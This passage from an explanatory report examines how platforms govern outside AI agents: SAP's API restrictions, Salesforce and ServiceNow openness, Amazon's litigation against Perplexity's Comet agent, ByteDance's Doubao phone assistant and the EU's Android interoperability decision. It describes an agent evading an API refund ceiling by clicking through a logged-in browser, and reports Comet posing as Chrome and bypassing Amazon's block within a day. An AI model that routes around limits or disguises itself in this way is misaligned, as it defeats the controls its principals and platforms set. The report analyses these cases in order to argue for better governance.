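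Salesforce, which makes software for tracking customers, announced *Headless 360* in April. "Headless" means that a program can use the software without its screens. According to Techzine, a technology news site, Headless 360 makes all data, workflows and actions available through an API, an MCP tool or a typed command. It came with more than 60 new MCP tools, which work from any program that supports MCP, such as Claude Code or Cursor. ServiceNow followed within weeks with *Action Fabric*, which opens its workflows, approval chains and business rules to outside agents through APIs and MCP.

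In both designs, the customer picks the model and the platform carries out the operation. Techzine's example is a disputed credit card charge, which requires changes in several financial systems, always in the same order. The company defines those steps once as a workflow, and the outside agent starts it with a single call. The agent still decides whether to dispute the charge, but the steps that follow are ordinary software that the company can test in advance.

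For the shop, this could mean one workflow that checks the order, pays the refund and writes the confirmation. An agent with permission for that workflow alone could not pay the refund before checking the order. This works well for routine work. But an agent with permission for *everything* Headless 360 offers can do about as much as a human administrator, so this openness makes scopes and ceilings more important.

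### Section 2.2.2 of SAP's API policy

Many large companies keep their accounts, orders and staff records in software made by SAP, whose own agents are called Joule. Suppose the shop keeps its books in SAP, and the helpdesk agent, which comes from another company, needs to record the 60-dollar refund there too. It would have to find the invoice and post a credit note against it, which takes several API calls in an order the agent works out for itself.

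SAP's API policy, published in April 2026, prohibits using its APIs to interact with autonomous or "generative AI systems that plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" (SAP, 2026, section 2.2.2). The same section prohibits scraping and large-scale data extraction. Both prohibitions have an exception for architectures, data services and pathways that SAP has endorsed for the purpose.

Other parts of the policy make this harder to get round:

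- Customers may use only *published* APIs, and only for the purposes that SAP documents.
- SAP may monitor API use and may throttle, suspend or end access if a customer breaks the rules.
- Customers and third parties may not use proxies, gateways, custom code or impersonation to avoid the controls.

The policy leaves in place any data export that the law requires SAP to provide.

Section 2.2.2 is an unusual platform-level limit because it restricts what sort of program may make a request, even if the user has permission for the operation and her employer approves of the agent. A conventional script that posts the same credit note with the same calls in a fixed order could be within the rules. The commerce service's 100-dollar ceiling, by contrast, restricts what an agent may do.

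The section is about API use, so it doesn't clearly cover an agent that works through SAP's screens in an employee's browser. Those screens also send requests to SAP's servers, possibly to interfaces that SAP hasn't published, and a separate clause forbids third-party applications from interacting with such interfaces "in any manner". It seems open to argument whether a browser agent interacts with those interfaces or only operates SAP's own application.

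Some customers may not have to comply with the policy. SAP treats it as part of its product documentation, and National Law Review's *SAP's New API Policy Raises New Compliance and Continuity Risks* (2026) advises customers to check whether their contracts let SAP add obligations by publishing documentation later. A contract may, for example, exclude terms posted online. But even if a customer has a good legal argument, SAP could throttle its connection before the dispute is resolved.

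### SAP's reasons

SAP gives three main reasons. The first is load. In a presentation to customers, SAP reports that automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and creating spikes that its APIs weren't built to absorb. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* quotes Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, making a similar point about "mass data requests or millions of calls". Many customers share SAP's cloud systems, so one company's runaway agent could slow another company's payroll.

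The second reason is security. Staff may connect agents without telling anyone, and attackers may target the software that agents depend on. The third is accuracy. SAP warns in its technical guidance that an agent connected directly to raw APIs, without information about what the business data means, will often pick the wrong records and may post incorrect transactions. For the shop, that could mean a credit note against the wrong customer's invoice. SAP gives no error rates, but the warning is plausible because field names in large accounting systems can be hard to interpret.

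These reasons don't all support the same rule. Load is a strong argument for quotas, which work whether the excess traffic comes from an agent or a badly written script, and the policy already provides for rate limits on each API. Security calls for identifying the agent and limiting its scope, which a delegated token can do. Accuracy is the best argument for routing agents through software that accounts for the business process. But a wrong credit note mostly hurts the customer who chose the agent, so it's less clear why SAP should decide how that agent gets access.

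### The critics' case

The main objection is lock-in. Techzine argues that if Joule really is better, customers will choose it without being legally required to. It points out that Salesforce and ServiceNow have also built AI into their platforms and still allow direct access. SAP could have put controls and tighter rate limits on its APIs instead.

Techzine's other complaint is *double inference*. If a helpdesk agent has to go through Joule, the agent's own model first interprets the worker's request, and then Joule's model interprets the agent's request. That costs more, takes longer and adds another chance of misunderstanding. Thomas Saueressig, a member of SAP's management, told Techzine that Joule has the context to carry out complex tasks correctly, and that companies should use ordinary automation through the public APIs for work that follows fixed rules. Techzine replied that an outside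 agent isn't allowed to start that automation by calling the API.

Commercial motives are easy to suspect here. Techzine cites a customer survey in which 3% of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77% of those already using AI used Microsoft Copilot. Saueressig objected that fewer than 100 organisations took part. The small sample makes the 3% figure imprecise, but Joule use was probably still not widespread. He also said that 68% of SAP's Fortune 500 customers use SAP AI, but that figure isn't specific to Joule.

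SAP has also charged for indirect access before. In 2017 a British judge found that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP more than 54 million pounds, because people using Salesforce had reached SAP data through a connection between the two systems.

ERP Today distinguishes between owning data and controlling the technical routes to it. The policy doesn't transfer ownership of customers' data, and Klein has said that customers don't have to pay for access to it. But the shop may own every invoice in the system and still be unable to choose which agent reads them, or how quickly.

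Uncertainty makes planning difficult even for customers who accept the principle. DSAG's *New SAP API Policy*, a statement from the German-speaking SAP user group, accepts that SAP has legitimate security concerns but warns that the policy could harm customers' planning and capacity to innovate. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* lists what was missing: protection for existing integrations, a numerical threshold for "large-scale" extraction, prices for 2027, and a commitment on how fast SAP will publish new APIs. SAP's presentation partly addresses the first point by promising that integrations using published APIs as documented should continue and that SAP will talk to customers before restricting anything, but the policy itself includes neither promise.

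SAP's handling of ODP-RFC shows how it can withdraw access in practice. Some customers used this internal interface to copy data out of SAP in bulk. SAP classed it as off limits, provided a tool for checking whether a company depended on it, and released a patch on June 9 that restricts it. According to ASUG, the SAP user group for the Americas, affected customers can suspend the patch until December 31, 2026, and can get the same data through a documented alternative. SAP was fairly considerate in how it closed the route, but customers couldn't choose to keep it.

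### What SAP's gateways allow

SAP rejects the claim that it has shut out other companies' agents. Its presentation tells customers that they can use any third-party AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture. The helpdesk agent has two main routes:

| | MCP Gateway | Agent Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent calls | A tool built from an API | A Joule agent |
| Who plans the steps | The outside agent | Joule |
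| Protocol | MCP | A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard for messages between agents |
| What SAP recommends it for | Specific integration tasks | Work that several agents share |

Of the two, the MCP Gateway more closely resembles Headless 360. It lets a company turn selected APIs into tools, require agents to register, give each agent a credential with limited scope, and log its calls. Techzine describes the gateway as a paid route to data that customers could previously reach directly, and says it lacks the business context that SAP reserves for Joule.

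With the Agent Gateway, the outside agent names a Joule *scenario*, supplies the data and waits for an answer. SAP's *Integrating Joule Agents into Your Ecosystem* describes the credential as a token that carries a named user's identity, so SAP can apply that user's permissions. But the shop's own enforcement point has less to check. It may be able to read a request to "resolve the complaint on order 4417", while the credit note and its amount appear only later, inside SAP. Access through another company's agent can therefore prevent the shop from checking the arguments that make an API easy to govern.

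It is hard to establish how much of this worked by late 2026. In a copy of its architecture page dated October 2, SAP warned that two-way communication with third-party agents through the Agent Gateway was not yet supported. On October 27, SAP (2026) announced improvements that allow third-party agents to invoke Joule agents through a governed gateway, but didn't give a date for general availability. Three days later, ITWeb's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (2026) quoted Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, as saying that the gateway ensured "full interoperability". SAP may have finished the work in October, but a customer should ask for a demonstration with the agent it plans to use.

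Section 2.2.2 appears not to have changed. In August, SAP was still citing it in the documentation for one of its own MCP adapters, which turns customers' own applications into tools. SAP warns in the same documentation that this adapter is not an endorsed route for giving agents access to SAP's APIs. The October announcements are about endorsed routes, which can widen what agents may do without a change to the clause.

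The rules for MCP servers that customers run themselves are confusing. SAP's guidance allows these servers if the customer follows the full API policy, including its general controls. One of those controls, section 2.2.2, makes permission depend on whether the server counts as an endorsed architecture. The guidance describes customer-run servers but does not explicitly say that they do.

The technical conditions in the same guidance are much clearer, and they are good advice for any API. The server has to exchange the user's token for a delegated one, set its rate limit no higher than that of the API behind it, and log every call. A shop could apply all three conditions to its refund tool without buying anything from SAP.

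### Broad APIs and missing ones

An API can give an agent almost as much access as a login. Suppose a shop's commerce service offers a single operation, `update_order`, that can change any field of an order. An agent that needs it to mark a kettle as returned could also use it to change the delivery address or the price. The call has typed arguments, but its name doesn't indicate which field it changes, so the shop would have to write a rule for each field.

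An intermediary can restrict an agent's access to such an API. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents an MCP server for SAP that lets an administrator list the APIs the server may use, by full name or by prefix. Full names are safer because a rule that allows every API whose name starts with "order" also allows any that SAP later adds with that prefix.

Many tasks have no API. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that many important applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs, which makes screen automation attractive for old and proprietary software. The shop's parcel company, for example, may offer only a web page for reporting damage, and nobody will build an API for three claims a month. A ban on screen automation would then send the worker back to filling in the form by hand, which may be acceptable at that volume but not for three hundred claims.

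In *MCPWorld*, agents with both routes did best and those restricted to MCP tools did worst by a wide margin, which suggests why many companies will want to keep both. That arrangement is also the hardest to govern, because the agent can pick whichever route has fewer controls.

An agent can bypass an API's limits even when it isn't under attack. Suppose it tries to refund 180 dollars for a coffee machine, and the API refuses because the shop's limit for agents is 100. If the agent also has a worker's logged-in browser, the obvious next step is to open the order page and click "Refund". The commerce service treats this as the worker's own action and issues the refund, even though the API enforced the limit as designed.

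*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that agents prefer structured calls and use the screen only when necessary, with the same policy and the same record of where data came from applying to both. For the refund, the host could block the commerce service's website in the agent's browser, since the API covers everything the agent needs there, and leave the parcel company's site open. Where a site has to stay open, a check on the requests that the agent's clicks trigger, as in ceLLMate, could enforce the same 100-dollar limit.

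A commerce service can withhold its API from an agent it doesn't trust, but it may not recognise the same agent in a customer's browser. Amazon's suit against Perplexity arose from an agent that shopped that way. If a platform makes its API too expensive or too narrow, it gives users a reason to send their agents through the browser, where it has the least control. Low-priced, well-scoped operations for common tasks would probably keep more agents on the governed API than a prohibition would.

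## When the platform forbids what the user allows

Suppose the customer whose kettle cracked gets her refund and tells an agent in her own browser to buy a new kettle on Amazon. The account and the money are hers, but Amazon doesn't want the agent to make the purchase and has told the agent's maker so.

At the shop, the employer could settle such a conflict because it had lent the worker her access, but the customer has no employer to settle hers. The intersection rule would still stop her agent, since it lets any platform narrow what a user allows. But the rule only describes how to combine permissions, not whether Amazon should have the power to refuse or whether a court will back Amazon if the agent continues anyway.

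Three disputes since 2025 have tested whether a platform can forbid what a user allows. Amazon banned an agent, and an American court had to decide whether the agent's maker was breaking an anti-hacking law. In China, popular apps blocked an assistant that came with a phone. In the EU, a regulator ordered Google to open Android to its rivals' assistants.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The law firm WSGR describes how the two work together, based on the court's opinion. For the kettle, the steps would be:

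1. The customer asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon.
2. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
5. The Assistant presses the button, and Comet sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps but don't contact Amazon's servers. Perplexity also says users' login details stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

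In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) gives its version of how the dispute began. It noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August 2025, disguised as Google Chrome. Amazon told Perplexity that its terms require agents to act openly, and Perplexity refused to comply. Amazon then added a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that bypassed it.

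Much of the argument concerned the *user-agent string*, a short text that a browser sends to identify its software to a website. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal when a user had switched on the Assistant. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), Amazon said such a string would let it block the Assistant.

If a platform's only response to recognizing an agent is to ban it, agents that identify themselves will lose users to disguised ones. This gives makers a strong reason to disguise their agents.

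### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued over Comet in November 2025, alleging that it broke Amazon's terms of service, made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk. Amazon also argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

Amazon's claims rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

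In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She considered the question close but found that Amazon was likely to win. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), her reason was that Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. On this reasoning, customers can't authorize an agent to enter their own accounts if Amazon objects.

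There was some precedent for this. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook told it to stop.

The injunction against Perplexity never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). Perplexity argued in the appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

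### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On August 4, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. They used the Supreme Court's definition of access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity's servers hadn't entered Amazon's, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

Amazon also argued that Perplexity had used the Assistant to gain entry. The judges rejected this too because, on the record before them, it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Sending screenshots to Perplexity and receiving instructions in return did not amount to entry by Perplexity.

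The Assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company. The court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The CFAA is also a criminal law, so the court read any ambiguity against liability. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution for using an AI assistant. California's law defines access more broadly, but liability under it also depends on who gains or causes access, so Amazon's state claim failed for the same reason.

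The court found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. SCC Online reports that the judges saw little evidence of cybersecurity risk. They also expected customers who had a bad experience through the Assistant to blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. They concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and needlessly hold back a new technology.

The court never weighed the customer's permission against Amazon's refusal, so the ruling is less of a victory for user consent than it looks. Because the court found that Perplexity probably didn't access Amazon's computers, it didn't need to decide whose authorization counted. It also didn't order Amazon to serve Comet.

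The result also depends on which computer sends the request. ChatGPT's agent mode operates a browser on a remote machine, so a court might decide the other way even if the customer gave it the same instruction and consent. According to the National Law Review, the outcome could change if, for example, the provider's own servers contact the website, the agent acts without a specific instruction, or the provider controls the login.

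WSGR advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. This is sensible legal advice, but it encourages companies to run agents in their users' browsers, where platforms find them hardest to recognise.

Commentators disagree about how long this distinction will last. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, considers the ruling legally and technically correct. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, is less certain in a comment below McCarthy's article. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce tickets. As he understands the case, the brokers ran the software, but RMG helped them avoid blocks by relaying their requests through network addresses associated with it. Goldman warns that a company that helps its users too much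 may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become legally responsible for what the agent does.

### Terms of service and the second round

The court ruled only on access under the two computer-crime laws. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for a tort, a civil wrong such as interfering with someone's property. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

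Enforcing those terms would shift the dispute to the customer, because she accepted them when she opened her account. Amazon could presumably close that account or sue her for breaking the contract, though a shop has good reasons not to do either. Goldman sees problems with either legal outcome. If websites can enforce any condition they write, people may face legal trouble for ordinary browsing. But Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

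In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the ruling, arguing that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon also complained more broadly that website owners were losing the ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

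By September 21, Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. The block shows how much power Amazon still has without an injunction. The complaint challenges the facts behind the August ruling. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers play a different role from the one the judges described, the judges' reasoning may no longer apply.

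Some of the new claims have survived. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about actions by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), published on December 1, reports that the judge cut parts of the suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. Both sets of claims could matter a lot, because an employee who contacts Amazon is clearly a person, and the August account of who contacts Amazon may not fit Apple's devices if the Assistant works differently there.

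### The Doubao phone

An assistant built into a phone can access much more than one in a browser. In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a Nubia phone made by ZTE. A user could ask for the best price on a kettle, and the assistant would open several shopping apps and compare prices.

The assistant relied on an Android permission called `INJECT_EVENTS`, which lets software send taps and keystrokes to any app on the phone. Android reserves this permission for software that carries the phone's system signature, so users can't grant it to an ordinary app. ByteDance said the assistant also needed the user's consent, so both the phone's maker and its owner had agreed. The makers of the other apps had not agreed, but their apps received the assistant's taps much as they would receive the user's.

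Within days, users reported trouble logging in to Tencent's messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate it. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, its payment affiliate Alipay and several banking apps reportedly restricted the assistant too. ByteDance then limited the assistant's use in financial apps, some games and apps that pay users rewards for activity.

ByteDance argues that the phone's owner bought the phone and asked for the task, and that the assistant only does what she could do by hand in the same apps. The companies that restricted the assistant also had commercial reasons, since Tencent and Alibaba both make competing assistants.

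The apps' case is that requiring a person to tap the screen is a form of security. A banking app can't tell whether a tap comes from the customer, an assistant that has understood her correctly, or an assistant misled by a hostile message. A WeChat conversation also includes messages from people who never agreed to let an assistant read them.

A Chinese proposal called *dual authorization* would require the user to permit the task and the app to permit an agent to operate it. This is the intersection rule again, with the app's maker setting the second limit. It would have protected the banks from an assistant whose risks they hadn't assessed. But an assistant comparing prices across ten shopping apps would have needed permission from all ten. Any of them could have refused, and those with high prices would have had the most reason to.

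Dual authorization also doesn't specify what counts as a good reason to refuse. A bank that blocks payments by agents and a shop that blocks comparisons with its competitors would be using the same right.

### The EU's Android decision

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses that problem for a few very large companies, which it calls *gatekeepers*. Article 6(7) requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how this requirement applies to AI assistants. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and many of the features that an assistant needs were available almost exclusively to Gemini, Google's own assistant.

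The decision covers 11 features:

| Purpose | Features | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Holding down the home button; listening for a spoken wake word | No |
| Understanding the situation | Central access to data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Understanding the situation | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
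| Taking action | App Functions and similar links to apps; screen automation; changing system settings | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | Android's built-in AI models; running other AI models; working in the background | No |

Google has to provide these features free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. The features must work as well for rival assistants as for Google's own, without extra steps for the user, and Google can't reserve them for the user's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own assistant, other assistants must get it at the same time.

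Google may limit five features to assistants that meet objective standards for privacy, security and system integrity. The choice of features is somewhat counterintuitive. An assistant may need a certificate to use an app's "create a note" function, even though the app's developer has deliberately offered it. But to receive live sound and video from the phone, the assistant needs only the same kind of user consent that Google's assistant needs.

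The decision partly adopts dual authorization. According to the Commission's description, both the app and the user must have chosen to share App Functions and data stored by apps. For screen automation, the description mentions only the user's consent. A certified assistant could therefore open an app and tap "Buy" even if the app's developer had declined to offer a "buy" function. But the obligations apply to Google, so the app itself could presumably still try to block the assistant, as WeChat did.

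The main deadlines are:

- **February 1, 2027:** Google publishes draft terms for certification.
- **May 1, 2027:** Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications. Each assessment must finish within four weeks.
- **August 1, 2027:** Google must have implemented the measures, which are due in Android 18.
- **August 1, 2028:** Android 19 must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

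An assistant that applied on the first day could get an answer by the end of May, about two months before the main deadline. The decision is legally binding, and Google can challenge it in court. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), such proceedings can't lead to a fine because they specify how to comply without judging whether the company has complied.

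### Who certifies Google's rivals

According to the European Commission, Google and independent third parties will certify assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) finds the third parties less independent than the Commission suggests, because Google approves them, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals.

The criteria also leave room for judgement. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether it is adequately hardened. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant based on "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could harm users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the measures don't set a legal standard for that evidence.

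The Commission took a stricter view in an earlier decision about Apple, saying that a gatekeeper can't decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7), and that "absent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power". According to Wolters Kluwer, the most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission considers agents riskier than the connected devices in Apple's case. That distinction seems reasonable, since headphones, unlike agents, can't place orders.

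It has also become harder for outsiders to check whether Google complies. The draft measures from April would have required Google to provide publishable versions of all its compliance reports, some of them monthly. Under the final decision, Google must do this automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for other reports only if the Commission asks. The Commission also dropped several requirements to open particular APIs. Google must still provide the same abilities, but it can choose how. Rivals could have tested a documented API themselves, but now they may have to persuade the Commission to investigate.

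### Google's and Apple's objections

When the Commission opened the case in January, Google argued that more rules would harm privacy, security and innovation. The certification programme partly addresses this objection because it lets Google keep unsafe assistants away from the most sensitive features.

Apple doesn't make Android, but it is subject to the same article of the DMA. In its response to the April draft, Apple (2026) argued that the measures would create unjustifiable privacy and security risks. It said voice activation could record people by accident or without permission, and that letting assistants access data and act in apps would create further risks. It also argued that the measures conflicted with EU cybersecurity rules.

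These risks are real, but most also apply to Gemini. A phone that is always listening for "Hey Google" can also record someone by accident. The objection is strongest where adding assistants adds risk, since each additional company that receives screen contents could leak or misuse them. Apple's response predates the final decision, which added certification for data access and actions but not for wake words.

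The think tank briefing *The DMA Compliance Trap* (EPICENTER, 2026) proposes a compromise in which every assistant would get the same level of access as an ordinary app, but would need certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deep access to the system. The final decision resembles this proposal, except that Google runs the certification programme. The briefing also warns that the measures suit today's conversational assistants but include no way to revise access rights as assistants start to act without continuous supervision.

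### What a veto can protect

The best reason for a platform veto is that a user can consent to risks only on her own behalf. A customer who lets an agent use her Amazon account can accept the risk of receiving the wrong kettle, but not a risk to Amazon's servers or to other customers.

The argument about shared systems depends on evidence, and Amazon offered little at this early stage of its case. One customer's agent buying a kettle probably puts no more load on Amazon than the customer would. Millions of agents checking prices every minute would add more load, but a rate limit would be a more precise response than a ban, as with SAP's API policy.

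The security case for platform limits is stronger with the Doubao phone because a single permission covered every app. If a hostile message in a chat took control of the assistant, the attack could move to a shopping app and then to a bank. The phone's owner might accept that risk without understanding it, and her bank might then have to deal with the fraud, so it seems reasonable to ask the bank before operating its app.

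Protecting other people's data is a good reason to restrict an assistant in WeChat but a poor one on Amazon, where the account mostly contains the customer's own orders. WeChat users can already share a conversation by photographing or forwarding it, but an assistant makes sharing easier and more routine, and sends the messages to a company that the other participants may know nothing about. The same concern applies to an Android assistant that reads messages to make suggestions, a feature that may require certification.

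Liability is harder to assess because the rules are unsettled. If Comet buys the wrong kettle, the customer may ask Amazon for a refund even though Amazon did nothing wrong. The Ninth Circuit expected her to blame the Assistant, but the company a customer blames isn't always the one that pays for the return. A rule that makes the agent's maker pay for the agent's mistakes would address this more directly than letting the platform exclude the agent. Until such rules exist, a platform that has to pay for other companies' errors has a legitimate interest in choosing which companies' agents to allow.

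### Why platforms may misuse a veto

In all three disputes, the platform competes with the agent it wants to restrict. Amazon has the shopping assistant Rufus and the "Buy For Me" tool, Tencent and Alibaba have their own assistants, and Google has Gemini. A platform that can exclude rival agents can make its own agent the only convenient one, even if users would prefer another.

A commercial motive doesn't make a security argument false. Amazon could sincerely worry about screenshots of customer accounts and also want to protect its advertising. Its complaint about ad views involves both concerns, since advertisers shouldn't pay for an ad that only a program has seen. But Amazon could easily remove those views if agents identified themselves, so the problem is a stronger reason to require identification than to ban agents.

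How much a veto harms users also depends on how easily they can go elsewhere. If a small kettle shop bans agents, customers can buy from another shop. But leaving WeChat means losing touch with people who use nothing else, and replacing an Android phone is expensive. This is a good argument for limiting gatekeepers' vetoes while leaving small businesses free to refuse agents, as the DMA broadly does. Amazon's store falls in between, because customers have alternatives but may find fewer products or higher prices elsewhere.

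A platform's behaviour can help show whether security is a pretext. One sign is whether it imposes the same restriction on its own agent, and another is whether a rival can do anything to comply. Perplexity could have met Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves. If Amazon had then let the Assistant shop under reasonable limits, its case would look much stronger. But Amazon said that identification would let it block the Assistant, which suggests that compliance might not have been enough.

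Perplexity's behaviour weakens its case in a similar way. If Amazon's account is right, Perplexity evaded a block within a day instead of waiting to find out whether its agent would be accepted if it identified itself openly. A court may reasonably conclude that a user's consent doesn't give her agent permission to disguise itself.

### Certification, equal terms and stated reasons

The disputes suggest three remedies that fall short of either an absolute veto or a right for every agent to enter.

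| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certification by third parties | Excluding unsafe agents without letting a competitor judge them | The platform may write the criteria or choose the certifier |
| Equal terms for the platform's own agent | Stopping a platform from favouring itself | Some differences between agents are justified |
| Stated reasons for refusal | Exposing pretexts and letting an agent's maker fix a fault | Reasons achieve little if nobody can check them |

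Certification suits powerful permissions that cover a whole device, such as the one Doubao used. A bank could accept any assistant that had passed an agreed test, without negotiating separately with each maker. The certifier has to be independent of the platform, and the Android programme is weak on this point. A certificate also describes the agent as it was when tested, and the agent's maker may replace the model a month later. Formal certification would probably be excessive for a website like Amazon's. It would favour companies that can afford the process, and Amazon can use its own servers to limit what an agent does.

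Equal terms address self-preference most directly. Android's rule that rivals get new functions at the same time as Gemini is a good example because anyone can check the dates. But equal treatment can't always mean identical treatment. Rufus works with data that Amazon already holds, whereas Comet sends screenshots of the customer's account to another company. Amazon could fairly require Perplexity to explain what happens to those screenshots. Amazon would find it harder to justify letting Rufus complete a purchase while refusing every other agent that asks the customer for the same confirmation.

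The easiest remedy is for platforms to state their reasons, which would help in all three disputes. Perplexity could check a specific claim like "Your agent placed 40 orders in a minute" against its own records and correct any error, but it couldn't do that with a reason as vague as "security." The reasons also need to reach someone who can overrule the platform, such as a court or a regulator. Otherwise, the platform can give a better-sounding reason the next time.

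For the customer buying the kettle, the most workable arrangement would combine parts of all three. Comet would identify the Assistant, Amazon would apply published limits to it, and Amazon would have to name the limit the Assistant had broken before blocking it. Neither company has offered this, probably because Perplexity would have to stop disguising the Assistant and Amazon would lose some control.
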